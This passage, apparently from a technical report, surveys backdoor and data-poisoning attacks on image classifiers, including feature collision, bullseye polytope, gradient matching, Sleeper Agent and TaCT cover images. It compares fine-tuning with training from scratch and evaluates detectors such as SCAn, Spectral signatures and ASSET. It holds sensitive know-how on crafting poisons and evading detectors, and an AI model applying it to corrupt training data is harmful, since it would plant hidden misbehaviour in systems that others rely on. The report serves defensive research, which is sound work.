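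| Largest pixel change | Success, no defence | Success after Deep k-NN | Poisons Deep k-NN found | Success after SAGE | Poisons SAGE found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 0% | 34 of 500 | 0% | 490 of 500 |
| 16 | 25% | 10% | 85 of 500 | 0% | 497 of 500 |
| 22 | 35% | 10% | 115 of 500 | 0% | 496 of 500 |

Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so one trial changes the rate by 5 percentage points. Deep k-NN missed most of the poisons, probably because most of them never got close enough to the test image to have neighbours with a different label. As the pixel limit rose, Deep k-NN found more poisons and the undefended attack succeeded more often, which fits this explanation. The poisons that mattered most to the attack were also the easiest to find, so removing a minority of the poisons weakened it considerably.

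The undefended rates are also far below the 100% that Shafahi and colleagues achieved with one poison. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so an attacker has far fewer pixels to move the features with. ResNet-18 also passes just 512 features to its head, so a head trained on 50,000 images is much less able to fit a few odd ones. Feature collision seems to work best with large images and small fine-tuning sets, and many real uses of a downloaded network involve both.

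SAGE starts from a few images that a forensic expert has already labeled, by default two poisons and 20 clean images. It compares each remaining training image with these, using an extractor trained on a separate dataset, and removes the image if it resembles the poisons more than the clean ones. Against feature collision, it discarded between 769 and 995 images in total, at most 2% of the set. Relying on confirmed poisons is a serious limitation, because a victim who has found two already knows about the attack.

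EPIC, the method in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), requires no verified images. It drops training images whose effects on the weights would be unlike those of the others. With a softer limit on pixel changes, feature collision succeeded in 40% of trials without EPIC and in none with it. Han and colleagues also measured a success rate of 0% after EPIC, but EPIC discarded about 9,200 of the 50,000 training images. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so a victim with plenty of data could accept the loss. It might do more harm to someone with a few hundred photographs per class.

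The victim can also defend the model after training, when the attacker has to show the patch. Subramanya and colleagues computed which part of each test image most influenced the prediction, covered it with a black square, and ran the model again. With ViT-Base, this cut the hidden trigger's success from 61.4% to 16.4% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. With ResNet-50, it lowered clean accuracy by ten points and did not weaken the attack, because the area identified as most influential usually missed the patch.

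## The same attack on networks trained from scratch

A hidden-trigger poison works because one particular extractor computes matching features for the poison and for triggered images. If the victim trains a network from random weights, that extractor does not exist when the attacker makes the poisons. The attacker can train a stand-in network, but the victim's network will start from different random weights and may learn different features.

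### A benchmark with both kinds of training

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested six poisoning attacks under the same rules. They use "target" for the image or class that the attacker wants misclassified, so their target class is the source class in this report. They use "base" for the class whose images the attacker turns into poisons. This is usually the class the attacker wants the model to output, which this report calls the target class.

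The fine-tuning test used a ResNet-18 pre-trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Its feature extractor was frozen, and a new linear head was trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. The from-scratch test used three kinds of network, each trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 500 of them poisoned. In both tests, the poisons made up 1% of the data and 10% of the target class. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255, and the backdoor attacks used a 5-by-5-pixel patch on a 32-by-32 image.

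| Attack | Frozen features, network known | Frozen features, network unknown | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22.0% | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33.0% | 7.0% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85.0% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26.0% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 5.0% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10.0% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

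Only the last two attacks use a trigger. The others try to make the network misread one unaltered image.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, developed the attack that did best on frozen features. Ordinary feature collision moves each poison's features as close as it can to those of the attacked image v. Bullseye polytope instead puts the features of v at the centre of a group of k poisons x_1 to x_k, by minimising

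‖R(v) − (1/k) Σ R(x_j)‖²

under the same kind of pixel limit, where R is again the feature extractor. (The full version adds up this distance, suitably scaled, over several stand-in networks.) A linear head's score for the average of several feature vectors is the average of its scores for each of them. So if training puts all the poisons on the target side of the boundary, v ends up there too, even if no single poison is close to it. The poisons' individual misses only have to cancel out.

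The fall from 85% to 2.3% for bullseye polytope is far too large to be due to chance. The hidden-trigger figures are much weaker evidence. Schwarzschild and colleagues seem to have counted one triggered image per trial, so 10% would be ten successes in 100 trials, with a standard error of 3 points. Their appendix gives 2% instead of 10% for the same test, and its from-scratch rates for the three networks (0%, 4% and 1%) average 1.7%, not 2.7%.

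They also repeated the fine-tuning test with datasets of seven sizes, always with 1% poison, and the hidden trigger did best at the size used in the benchmark. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images, the same numbers as in the from-scratch test, it succeeded in 4% of trials. Ordinary mistakes could explain much of that, since a clean ResNet-18 fine-tuned on 2,500 images got about 20% of test images wrong, or roughly 2% for each of the nine wrong classes. The hidden trigger hardly worked on this benchmark with either kind of training.

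Plain feature collision gives a fairer comparison because both tests used a ResNet-18 and 500 poisons among 50,000 images. The attack succeeded in 18% of trials when the network was frozen and in none when it was trained from scratch.

On Tiny-ImageNet, bullseye polytope succeeded in every trial on a frozen VGG16 and in 44% of trials on a VGG16 trained from scratch, compared with 32% for gradient matching from scratch. There were only 25 from-scratch trials, so the two attacks differ by three successes. Still, the 44% shows that collisions made on one network can sometimes persist in another that the victim trains later. Having 250 poisons, equal to half of a Tiny-ImageNet class, may have helped the attacker. The hidden trigger attack succeeded in 3% of trials on frozen features and in none from scratch.

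### When the attacker has the wrong extractor

Freezing the extractor helps the attacker much less if the attacker doesn't know which one the victim uses. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark, the success rate of bullseye polytope fell from 85% to 8.5% when the victim used a VGG11 or a MobileNetV2 and the attacker had only a ResNet-18. That is closer to the from-scratch result than to the 85% for a known extractor.

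An attacker can compensate by making the poisons on several networks at once. In a further test by Schwarzschild and colleagues, feature collision with 250 poisons succeeded on unknown networks in 17% of trials with one stand-in network and 69% with several. But 250 is a very large number of poisons, equal to the size of a whole class in the fine-tuning set.

The attack's success also depends on the stand-ins' training data. Aghakhani and colleagues used 18 stand-ins to make a frozen network classify a frog as a ship. The attack succeeded about 47% of the time when the stand-ins had been trained on the same images as the victim's extractor, and between 20% and 25% of the time when the two training sets had no images in common. An attacker therefore has the best chance against someone who fine-tunes a standard public model.

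Full fine-tuning lies between using a frozen extractor and training from scratch. Convex polytope is an earlier attack that surrounds the attacked image with poisons but doesn't centre it among them. Aghakhani and colleagues report that it succeeded less than 5% of the time under full fine-tuning if the poisons matched the image only in the last layer of features. Matching in several layers at once made the attack workable again, and bullseye polytope then succeeded 51% of the time on photographs of cars. The tests fine-tuned the victim networks at a low learning rate on only about 500 images, so the networks' features probably didn't change much.

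### Tests that reused the pre-training data

The hidden trigger attack's success rate on this benchmark is 10% at best, far below the 56% that Saha and colleagues measured on pairs of ImageNet classes. To find out why such results vary, Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced the attack in a CIFAR-10 setting close to the original, where it succeeded in 69% of trials. They then changed one part of the set-up at a time.

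| Set-up | Hidden-trigger success |
|---|---|
| Small AlexNet, 8-by-8 patch, 800 poisons | 69% |
| Patch of 5 by 5 pixels | 33% |
| Patch of 3 by 3 pixels | 20% |
| Pre-training with flipped and cropped images | 11% |
| ResNet-18 in place of AlexNet | 18% |
| ResNet-18 pre-trained on CIFAR-100 | 25% |
| Poisons made on AlexNet, victim uses ResNet-18 | 2% |

Randomly flipping and cropping training images is standard practice, and few people would now choose a small AlexNet, so the original set-up was unusually favourable to the attacker.

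They also object that many supposed tests of transfer learning did not actually test it. The original CIFAR-10 experiments with feature collision, convex polytope and the hidden trigger all fine-tuned the network on images it had already seen in pre-training, so the attacker in effect poisoned the training set only for the last few passes through it. A real user would normally fine-tune on new images, often of new classes. The ImageNet pairs have a milder version of the same problem, because AlexNet had already learned to recognise all those classes.

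Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that attacks may do worse in proper transfer learning, where the network hasn't seen the fine-tuning images before, but their figures don't establish this for the hidden trigger. The test with a CIFAR-100 extractor changed the network as well as the pre-training data. The attack succeeded 25% of the time in that test, compared with 69% on the original AlexNet and 18% on a ResNet-18 that had already seen the fine-tuning images. The difference between 18% and 25% is within the margin of error. Feature collision and convex polytope also did better on the CIFAR-100 extractor than on a ResNet-18 with reused data. Reusing the data makes a test unrealistic, but it may not be why the attacks looked strong.

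### A problem with two levels

An attacker who wants to poison a network trained from scratch has to predict the result of the whole training run. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, write this as two nested problems. Let δ stand for all the pixel changes to the poisons, p for the trigger, t for the target class and ℓ for the training loss. The attacker wants to choose δ to minimise

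average of ℓ(F(x + p; θ(δ)), t) over images x of the source class

where θ(δ) are the weights that the victim gets by minimising

Σ ℓ(F(x_i + δ_i; θ), y_i) over the training set.

In the outer problem, the attacker's loss is low when the trained network assigns triggered source images to the target class. The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training. The attacker cannot change the weights directly, so they can affect the outer loss only through the images the victim trains on. They can change only a small share of those images, and must keep every pixel change below a limit.

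When a network is trained from scratch, a small change to one poison alters every later step of training. Calculating the effect of that change exactly would require differentiating through the entire run, which is impractical for a deep network. With a frozen extractor, the attacker can avoid this calculation, because a poison whose features exactly match those of a triggered image affects the head as that image would at every step.

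MetaPoison, an earlier method, simulated only a couple of training steps ahead and averaged over 24 networks at different stages of training. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) put the computation it required at the equivalent of 8,893 passes through the training data. They estimated that poisoning ImageNet with MetaPoison would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor. Their own method, gradient matching, took less than four hours.

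### Gradient matching

Gradient matching makes the poisons push the network's weights in the direction the attacker wants. Suppose the attacker could simply add triggered source images to the training set with the target label. Training on them would move the weights against a certain gradient, g_a. The attacker instead has to use correctly labelled images of the target class, whose gradient is g_p. In the notation of Souri and colleagues, the attacker alters the pixels of these images to minimise

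A = 1 − (g_p · g_a) / (‖g_p‖ ‖g_a‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

A training step of size η on the poisons changes the weights by −η g_p, which changes the attacker's loss by approximately −η (g_p · g_a). If the angle between g_p and g_a is less than 90 degrees, the dot product is positive, so each small step the victim takes to fit the poisons lowers the attacker's loss. Clean images in the same batch may push the weights the other way, but the attack works if the combined step still lowers the attacker's loss.

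Geiping and colleagues prove a version of this for the whole training set. If the full training gradient stays aligned with the attacker's gradient and the steps are small enough, every step lowers the attacker's loss. This is a strong condition, because the attacker optimises the alignment only for the weights of a stand-in network, not for all the weights the victim's network passes through. They therefore measured the alignment during training. It stayed positive throughout in the poisoned network, but in a clean network it started positive and then turned negative, so ordinary training worked against the attacker.

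Feature collision is a special case of gradient matching. In the earlier toy example, the gradient for a head weight was (p_k − y_k) · z, which depends on the image only through its features. Two images with the same features and the same label therefore produce the same gradient for the head. Feature collision matches the gradient for the last layer, which is enough when the victim trains only that layer. Gradient matching in general covers the weights of every layer.

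The most direct evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment in which Geiping and colleagues changed only the quantity that the attacker minimises. They trained the victim networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned to make the networks misclassify a single unaltered image.

| What the attacker minimises | Success on a 6-layer network | Success on ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
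| Angle between gradients | 86.3% | 90.0% |
| Distance to the centre of the poisons (bullseye) | 78.8% | 3.8% |
| Distance to each poison (feature collision) | 52.5% | 1.3% |

The difference is very large on ResNet-18, but on the small network both kinds of collision worked reasonably well, even though the victim trained from scratch. With the small network, the attacker could change pixels by up to 32 levels instead of 16, so the poisons may have looked somewhat like the attacked image. Features in a shallow network also stay closer to the pixels, so a resemblance in one network is more likely to hold in another. The experiment changed the depth and the pixel limit together, so we can't tell which mattered.

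Gradient matching was also fragile at first. Its success rate fell from 100% to 32.5% when the victim randomly flipped and cropped the training images. Applying the same random changes while making the poisons raised the rate to 91.3%.

### Sleeper Agent

Geiping and colleagues used gradient matching to attack one image at a time. Souri and colleagues turned it into a one-to-one backdoor by computing g_a from many source images with the trigger patch in random positions. Like Saha and colleagues, they started from correctly labelled photographs of the target class, changed each pixel by at most 16 levels, and kept the patch out of the training data.

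Souri and colleagues made two further changes. First, they poisoned the target-class images with the largest gradients, since these move the weights most. Second, they retrained the stand-in network while making the poisons. If the stand-in is trained only on clean data, the attacker aligns gradients for weights that the victim's network will never have, because the victim trains on poisoned data. The poisons' gradients change as the victim's network learns to fit them, and the alignment may disappear. So the researchers paused at regular intervals, trained the stand-in on the current poisoned dataset, and then continued adjusting the poisons with the new weights. Each round gives a better estimate of θ(δ) in the two-level problem, without differentiating through training.

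On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and 500 poisons, each change helped and the two together helped most.

| Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gradient matching, patch always in one corner | 19.3% |
| Gradient matching, patch in random positions | 34.0% |
| The same, with retraining | 59.4% |
| The same, with selected images instead of retraining | 63.5% |
| The same, with both | 85.3% |

The last figure is for four rounds of retraining. Two rounds gave 70.7% and eight gave 86.5%, so going beyond four rounds added little. Clean accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 92.3% without poison.

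Souri and colleagues then compared their attack with the original hidden-trigger method on networks trained from scratch. Both attacks used the same randomly chosen pairs of classes, number of poisons and pixel limit.

| Victim's network | Hidden trigger | Sleeper Agent |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.5% | 78.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.8% | 76.0% |
| VGG11 | 5.0% | 86.6% |
| Average | 4.1% | 80.5% |

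These rates come from 1,000 triggered source images, so they are much more reliable than the hidden-trigger figures in the benchmark. They show that poisons made by feature collision mostly can't plant this backdoor in a standard network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and some of the 4.1% may be ordinary misclassifications. The comparison also shows that the difficulty comes from using feature collision, since an equally well-hidden trigger can work without a pre-trained model if the attacker matches gradients instead of features.

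The attack needs a fair number of poisons. Its success rate was 24.7% with 50 poisons (1% of the target class), 49.8% with 100, and 72.5% with 250. It works best when the attacker knows the victim's architecture. Poisons made on a single ResNet-18 had a success rate of 29.1% against a MobileNetV2 and 32.0% against a VGG11. Poisons made on a mixed group of four stand-in networks, none with the victim's architecture, had success rates of 42% to 63% across three victims.

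On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 44% of the time when 0.05% of the training set was poisoned, and 22% of the time without retraining. A clean network would rarely pick the target class out of a thousand by accident, so the backdoor accounts for most of these successes. Souri and colleagues give the 0.05% as 500 images, all from the target class, which is more than a third of a typical ImageNet class. Clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

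Backdooring a whole class is harder than attacking a single image. On ImageNet, Sleeper Agent succeeded on 28% of triggered images when the limit on pixel changes was halved to 8 levels. With the same limit and the same share of poison, Geiping and colleagues made a ResNet-18 misclassify a single chosen image 80% of the time.

### Some pairs of classes hardly work at all

Souri and colleagues report that Sleeper Agent's success ranged from nearly all triggered images to very few, depending on the source and target classes. Success was above 95% in most CIFAR-10 trials, so an average of 85% means that a minority of trials had much lower success. In one set of 24 trials, each with its own random patch and pair of classes, the average was 82.1% with a standard error of 5.8 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 28 points between trials. Souri and colleagues suggest that objects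 in some classes fill so much of the image that they dominate it even with the patch in place.

This may explain some low success rates in a more recent comparison in *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which ran Sleeper Agent on a single pair of classes per dataset. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 61.3% of the time with 500 poisons. With 20 poisons and a lower pixel limit it succeeded 0.7% of the time, which is unsurprising with so few poisons. But on 100 ImageNet classes the success rate was 0%, even with 520 poisons and the original pixel limit of 16 levels. An unlucky choice of pair could explain that result, as could a difference in implementation.

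These experiments don't show whether Sleeper Agent's backdoors are one-to-one in effect. Souri and colleagues could have measured an off-source rate on CIFAR-10's ten classes, but they report only clean accuracy and success on the source class. Some leakage seems likely because, as with the original hidden trigger, the attacker's loss leaves out triggered images of other classes and the training set contains thousands of clean source images.

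### Poisons that contain the trigger

Mislabelled poisons with a visible trigger work both in fine-tuning and in training from scratch. They do not depend on a particular feature extractor, because the trigger itself is in the training data. The BadNets attack on handwritten digits was an early example without a pre-trained model.

In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of poison on a frozen extractor trained on a different image dataset, STL-10. They poisoned 20% of the target class in CIFAR-10, or about 2% of the dataset, and trained only a three-layer head. A patch worked on 92.2% of triggered images and a faint overlay on 89.1%. The attacker knew nothing about the extractor, a condition under which feature-collision attacks tend to fail.

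The two kinds of training differ in how quickly the network learns the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean images during the first passes through the data. A network trained from scratch learned the poisoned images faster than the clean ones. With a frozen extractor, the head learned the patched images about as fast as the clean ones, and the overlaid images more slowly. This fits Seddik and Seddik's finding that a visible trigger has to be stronger when the features are frozen than when they can adapt to it, though freezing the extractor evidently didn't stop the attack here.

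A poison can also contain the trigger and still have the right label. Yang and colleagues brighten and darken alternate pixels of some target-class images by a few levels, producing a faint checkerboard. The attack is many-to-one, but it is one of the few recently tested on modern networks with both training from scratch and fine-tuning. Using 100 ImageNet classes and 520 poisons, or 40% of the target class, they trained one network from scratch and fully fine-tuned three others pre-trained on ImageNet.

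| Victim's network | Training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | From scratch | 83.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Full fine-tuning | 82.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S | Full fine-tuning | 84.5% |
| Swin-T (a vision transformer) | Full fine-tuning | 79.2% |

The rates are almost the same for fine-tuned networks and those trained from scratch. Small differences between the rows mean little, because the networks differ and the fine-tuned ones had seen these classes before. There is no drop like the one from 85% to 2% for bullseye polytope.

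Vision transformers resisted this attack better than convolutional networks when Yang and colleagues trained both from scratch on CIFAR-10. With 20 poisons, the checkerboard trigger worked on between 89% and 99% of triggered images for four convolutional networks, but on only 50.2% for CCT, a small transformer with some convolutional layers, and 35.8% for ViT-Small. With 100 poisons, the rates rose to 76.1% for CCT and 53.6% for ViT-Small. The transformers also had the lowest clean accuracy, and Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers need more data than CIFAR-10 offers to learn either the classes or the trigger. The result for the pre-trained Swin-T is consistent with that explanation, so it would be unwise to rely on a transformer's design for protection.

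Including the trigger in the training data doesn't guarantee success, though, because the network can learn the trigger only if it is clear enough. The label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues also puts a patch on correctly labelled images. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced it with an 86% success rate on a network trained from scratch, but it succeeded in 1% of trials in their benchmark, which allowed only a very faint patch.

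FLIP, the label-only attack by Jha and colleagues, even worked far better on networks trained from scratch than on a frozen transformer. Whether fine-tuning makes a model easier to backdoor therefore depends on the attack. Fine-tuning helps an attacker whose poisons imitate the features of triggered images, if the attacker has the feature extractor and the victim leaves it largely unchanged. An attacker who can put a clear trigger in training images and mislabel them doesn't need that help.

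### Finding the poisons in each case

The kind of training also affects how well a defender can detect poisoned images from their features. Zhang and colleagues plotted the features of clean images and visible, mislabelled poisons after fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned the whole network, the poisons formed a separate group. When they trained only the head, the poisons mixed with the clean images, because a head on a frozen extractor can do little to separate them.

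Defences that look for such groups did badly on frozen features as a result. Activation clustering, which splits each class into clusters and discards suspicious ones, found 72% of the patched images but none of those with an overlay. After Zhang and colleagues removed the images it found and retrained the head, the patch still worked on 76% of triggered images. Spectral signatures found half of the patched images but also discarded 37% of the clean ones, and the patch still worked on 59% of triggered images. A user who trains only a head to save compute may therefore also find it harder to clean the data.

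Gradient-matching poisons are hard to find even after training from scratch. They do not need to resemble the attacked images in feature space, and Geiping and colleagues found that the poisons' features were distributed like those of clean images. Checks such as deep k-NN, which look for poisons whose neighbours have a different label, are therefore unlikely to detect them. Spectral signatures lowered Sleeper Agent's success rate from 85.3% to 37.2% and clean accuracy by about two points. Activation clustering lowered the success rate to 15.2%, but clean accuracy fell to 72.4%. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to the gradients so that no single image has much influence, lowered the success rate to 13.1% and clean accuracy to 70.0%.

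## Keeping the trigger to one source class: cover images on traffic signs

Most of the experiments so far report how often a trigger works on its source class, but not its effect on other classes. Tang and colleagues measured both, using a public set of 39,209 training photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes and a small network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers.

The leak described earlier came from the simplest attack, which added a small box to 200 mislabelled images from one source class. The trigger sent 99.6% of source-class images to the target class, but it also sent 54.6% of triggered images from all classes there. If the 43 classes count equally, the rate for images outside the source class was between 52% and 54%.

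### Why the trigger spread

*CASSOCK* had found that leakage rises with the number of source classes, but its tests with more source classes also used more poisoned images. Tang and colleagues varied the two separately. The table gives the share of triggered images from all classes that the model assigned to the target class.

| Poisoned images | All from one source class | 200 from each of several source classes |
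|---|---|---|
| 200 | 54.6% | – |
| 400 | 56.7% | 69.6% (two classes) |
| 600 | 59.9% | 74.9% (three classes) |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 83.1% (five classes) |
| 2,000 | 67.1% | 95.8% (ten classes) |

Using ten times as many images from the same class raised the figure by 12.5 points, while spreading the same total of 2,000 images over ten classes raised it by 41 points. Only a small part of the second rise comes from the attack working on more source classes. With ten source classes, the rate on the 32 classes that were neither source nor target must have been about 94%, again counting classes equally.

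The network had apparently learned to treat the box by itself as evidence for the target class. To check this, Tang and colleagues pasted the box onto random images that belonged to no class, and the model with a single source class assigned 98.7% of them to the target. The box worked far less often on real signs from other classes, probably because a real sign also carries evidence for its own class. This fits the toy model, in which leakage occurs only if the trigger's push exceeds an image's own-class margin.

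### What cover images add

The cover images here are correctly labelled signs from other classes with the box added. A network that relied on the box alone would misclassify them, so it must respond to the box and the source class together to fit both the cover images and the mislabelled ones. Tang and colleagues call this combination of mislabelled and cover images a targeted contamination attack, or TaCT.

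Mislabelled images made up 2% of the training set throughout, while the share of cover images varied. With 0.1% cover images, the trigger worked on 97.0% of source images, and the model misclassified 12.1% of triggered images from other classes. That misclassification rate fell to 8.5% with 0.2% cover images and 4.8% with 0.6%, then levelled off, reaching 4.7% with 1%. At 1%, the trigger worked on 98.0% of source images. Clean accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.9%, close to the unpoisoned network's 96.4%.

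This took surprisingly few cover images, since 0.1% of this dataset is about 40 images. Going by the first table, roughly 800 mislabelled images from one class with no cover images would have given an off-source rate of around 60%, so the first 40 cover images removed most of the off-source effect.

The remaining 4.7% may overstate how often the trigger still works on signs from other classes. Tang and colleagues describe the figure as a misclassification rate. If it counts every wrong answer, and not only those where the model chose the target class, much of it is ordinary error, since the same model misclassified 3.5% of signs without a trigger.

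The attack also worked on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a large face-recognition dataset. It succeeded on at least 93% of source images in every dataset with three of the four triggers, and on 81% to 85% with the fourth.

Cover images expose the trigger to anyone who inspects the data, and they require the attacker to get images into classes other than the target. But cover images are correctly labelled, so a search for mislabelled images would miss them.

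### Why detectors miss a source-specific trigger

Many detectors assume that a trigger works on images of any class. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for the smallest patch that turns images of every class into one chosen class. It does this for each class and flags any that needs an unusually small patch. A many-to-one trigger provides such a patch, but a perfect one-to-one trigger doesn't, because it works on only one of the 42 non-target traffic sign classes. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes a family of detectors that search for a pattern that raises the target's average probability over clean images from the other classes. With equal numbers of images from each class, a perfect one-to-one trigger would raise that average by at most about 2.4 percentage points.

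Two other methods test incoming images instead of the model. STRIP overlays the image with randomly chosen ones and flags it if the prediction hardly changes. This catches a trigger that overrides the rest of the image. With TaCT, the overlay also blurs the source-class features that the trigger needs, so the prediction changes much as it would for a clean image. SentiNet cuts out the part of the image that most influenced the prediction and pastes it onto other images. A source-specific trigger usually has no effect on these images because most of them come from other classes.

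Activation clustering relies on triggered images having unusual features, which they do when the trigger dominates. But with cover images in the training data, the features of triggered source-class images overlapped with those of normal target-class images in the two directions where the features varied most.

Tang and colleagues tested all four, along with their own method, SCAn. They set each detector to catch 95% of backdoors or triggered images and measured its false alarm rate. Random guessing would give a rate of 95%.

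| Detector | Signs, many-to-one | Signs, TaCT | CIFAR-10, many-to-one | CIFAR-10, TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| SentiNet | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| STRIP | 1.8% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| SCAn, on a whole training set | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn, on one image at a time | 0.20% | 0.32% | 0.19% | 0.47% |

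Neural Cleanse was no better than guessing. At its usual threshold, it flagged 89 of the 1,376 target classes in the poisoned sign models, or 6.5%, and 5.4% of the clean classes. STRIP did better on CIFAR-10 than on the signs, perhaps because one in ten random overlays comes from the source class in CIFAR-10, compared with one in 43 for the signs. Even when Tang and colleagues overlaid only images from the source class, STRIP's false alarm rate on the signs was 54.2%.

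The leak helps a defender. In a separate test, Tang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on backdoors that spread to different degrees. The further the trigger spread, the smaller the patch Neural Cleanse needed, and once the trigger worked on half of all images, the patch was small enough to stand out. A one-to-one attack without cover images may therefore be fairly easy to detect.

Two methods for cleaning a model only slightly reduced TaCT's attack success rate on CIFAR-10, one from 98% to 92% and the other from 76% to 74%.

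### SCAn, step by step

SCAn, short for statistical contamination analyzer, compares each class with all the others instead of studying it alone. It treats the feature vector r of an image from class c as a sum of two parts:

r = μ_c + ε

The identity μ_c is the same for every image of the class. The variation ε covers differences between images, such as lighting or viewing angle, and SCAn assumes that it follows the same normal distribution in every class. A poisoned target class contains two identities instead of one: one for the real target images and one for the triggered source images. SCAn looks for the second identity in five steps.

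1. Run the trained model on the training set and on a small set of clean images, and record the feature vectors.
2. Use the clean images to estimate S, the covariance matrix of the variation. It records how much features normally vary in each direction, and how they vary together.
3. For each class in the training set, estimate a single identity μ_c.
4. Split the same class into two groups. Start with a random split, estimate an identity for each group, reassign every image to the group it fits better, and repeat until the groups stop changing.
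5. Compare how well one group and two groups explain the features, and flag the classes where the second group helps far more than usual.

The comparison in step 5 is a likelihood ratio, which for normal distributions with a shared covariance becomes a difference between squared distances:

J_c = Σ [(r − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ_c) − (r − μ_j)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ_j)]

The sum runs over all images in the class, and μ_j is the identity of the group that contains the image. SCAn then divides the distance between J_c and the median over all classes by the typical size of such distances. It reports the class as poisoned if the result is above about 7.4.

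Ordinary clustering lacks the factor S⁻¹. Suppose triggered images differ from real target images by one unit in a direction where signs normally vary by a tenth of a unit, while brightness makes them vary by five units in another direction. Ordinary clustering would probably split the class into bright and dark images. SCAn measures each difference against the normal variation in that direction, so the backdoor's shift counts as ten standard deviations.

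The formula also shows how the number of poisons matters. *The "Beatrix'' Resurrections* (2022), a later paper on backdoor detection, analyses SCAn by taking μ_c as the average over all the clean and poisoned images in a class. If the split is also correct, the sum simplifies to

J_c = [n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] · Δ²

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of clean and poisoned images and Δ is the distance between the two identities, scaled by S. With 1,000 clean images, 50 poisons give about 48Δ² and 800 give about 444Δ². Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn needs to see about 50 triggered images before it can reliably recognise new ones arriving one at a time. An attacker who got by with a handful of optimised poisons might therefore escape it, though they did not test that.

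### How well SCAn's assumptions hold

SCAn needs only a small set of clean images. It still identified the target class when the clean set was only 0.3% the size of the whole dataset, and when up to 17% of the images in the clean set were themselves poisoned or cover images.

SCAn's comparison between classes is easier to disrupt. An attacker who plants several triggers with different targets raises J in several classes at once, so each stands out less. With a clean set 1% the size of the training data, SCAn began to miss some target classes at eight triggers. With a clean set of 18%, it could handle 21 target classes out of 43. Tang and colleagues spent a month searching for a trigger that would lower the target's score. They retrained the network at each of 10,000 steps and made no meaningful progress.

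The assumption that all classes vary in the same way suits traffic signs and faces, where the same changes in light and angle affect every class. It is less obviously true of general photographs, although SCAn also found the target class on ImageNet. In the face data, people with both baby and adult photographs had higher scores than other clean classes, though still well below the poisoned ones. A flower class that mixes close-ups with pictures of whole fields might score higher for the same reason.

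The number of classes matters too, and many small fine-tuning sets have only a few. With two classes, the final test can never flag anything. Both values of J lie equally far from their median, so both classes score 1/1.4826, or 0.67, whatever the data look like (1.4826 is a standard scaling constant). Tang and colleagues ran SCAn on a two-class problem, dogs and fish with 70 feature-collision poisons, but they compared the raw values of J, which was much higher for the poisoned class.

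### From training from scratch to fine-tuning

The traffic-sign networks started from random weights, so these results apply to training from scratch. Cover images should also work in fine-tuning, because they change which predictions lower the training loss, whatever the starting weights. It is less certain how many an attacker would need, especially with a frozen feature extractor, which cannot learn a new feature that combines the trigger with the source class.

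SCAn's results are harder to carry over, because the method needs the two groups in the target class to have different features. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compared detectors on networks trained from scratch on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and on networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on 4,500 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the share of poisons each method found when 20% of the data was poisoned.

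| Detector | Patch, from scratch | Patch, full fine-tuning | Overlay, from scratch | Overlay, frozen features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 91.8% | 82.3% | 97.7% | 11.6% |
| SPECTRE | 98.3% | 85.1% | 99.7% | 68.5% |
| Activation clustering | 89.1% | 21.6% | 96.9% | 0.6% |
| Beatrix | 98.9% | 64.4% | 99.7% | 13.1% |
| ASSET | 99.9% | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Like SCAn, the first four methods all examine features, and all found fewer poisons after fine-tuning. Pan and colleagues explain that a pre-trained network already has useful features for the poisoned images, so these features overlap more with those of the clean images. Zhang and colleagues saw this overlap only with a frozen extractor, so full fine-tuning may not always cause it. The smaller datasets could also explain part of the drop.

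ASSET avoids the problem by training a detector network to separate the two kinds of image. The network learns to have both a low loss on a small clean set and a high loss on the suspect training data. These aims roughly cancel for clean images, which appear in both sets, but the poisoned images appear only in the suspect data and end up with a high loss. After the patch attack with full fine-tuning, removing the images ASSET found and retraining cut the attack's success rate from 97.5% to 10.2%. The rate stayed above 93% with each of the older detectors.

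These attacks were many-to-one. A source-specific attack adds cover images, which contain the trigger but are correctly labeled. It is unclear which side of ASSET's division they would fall on.

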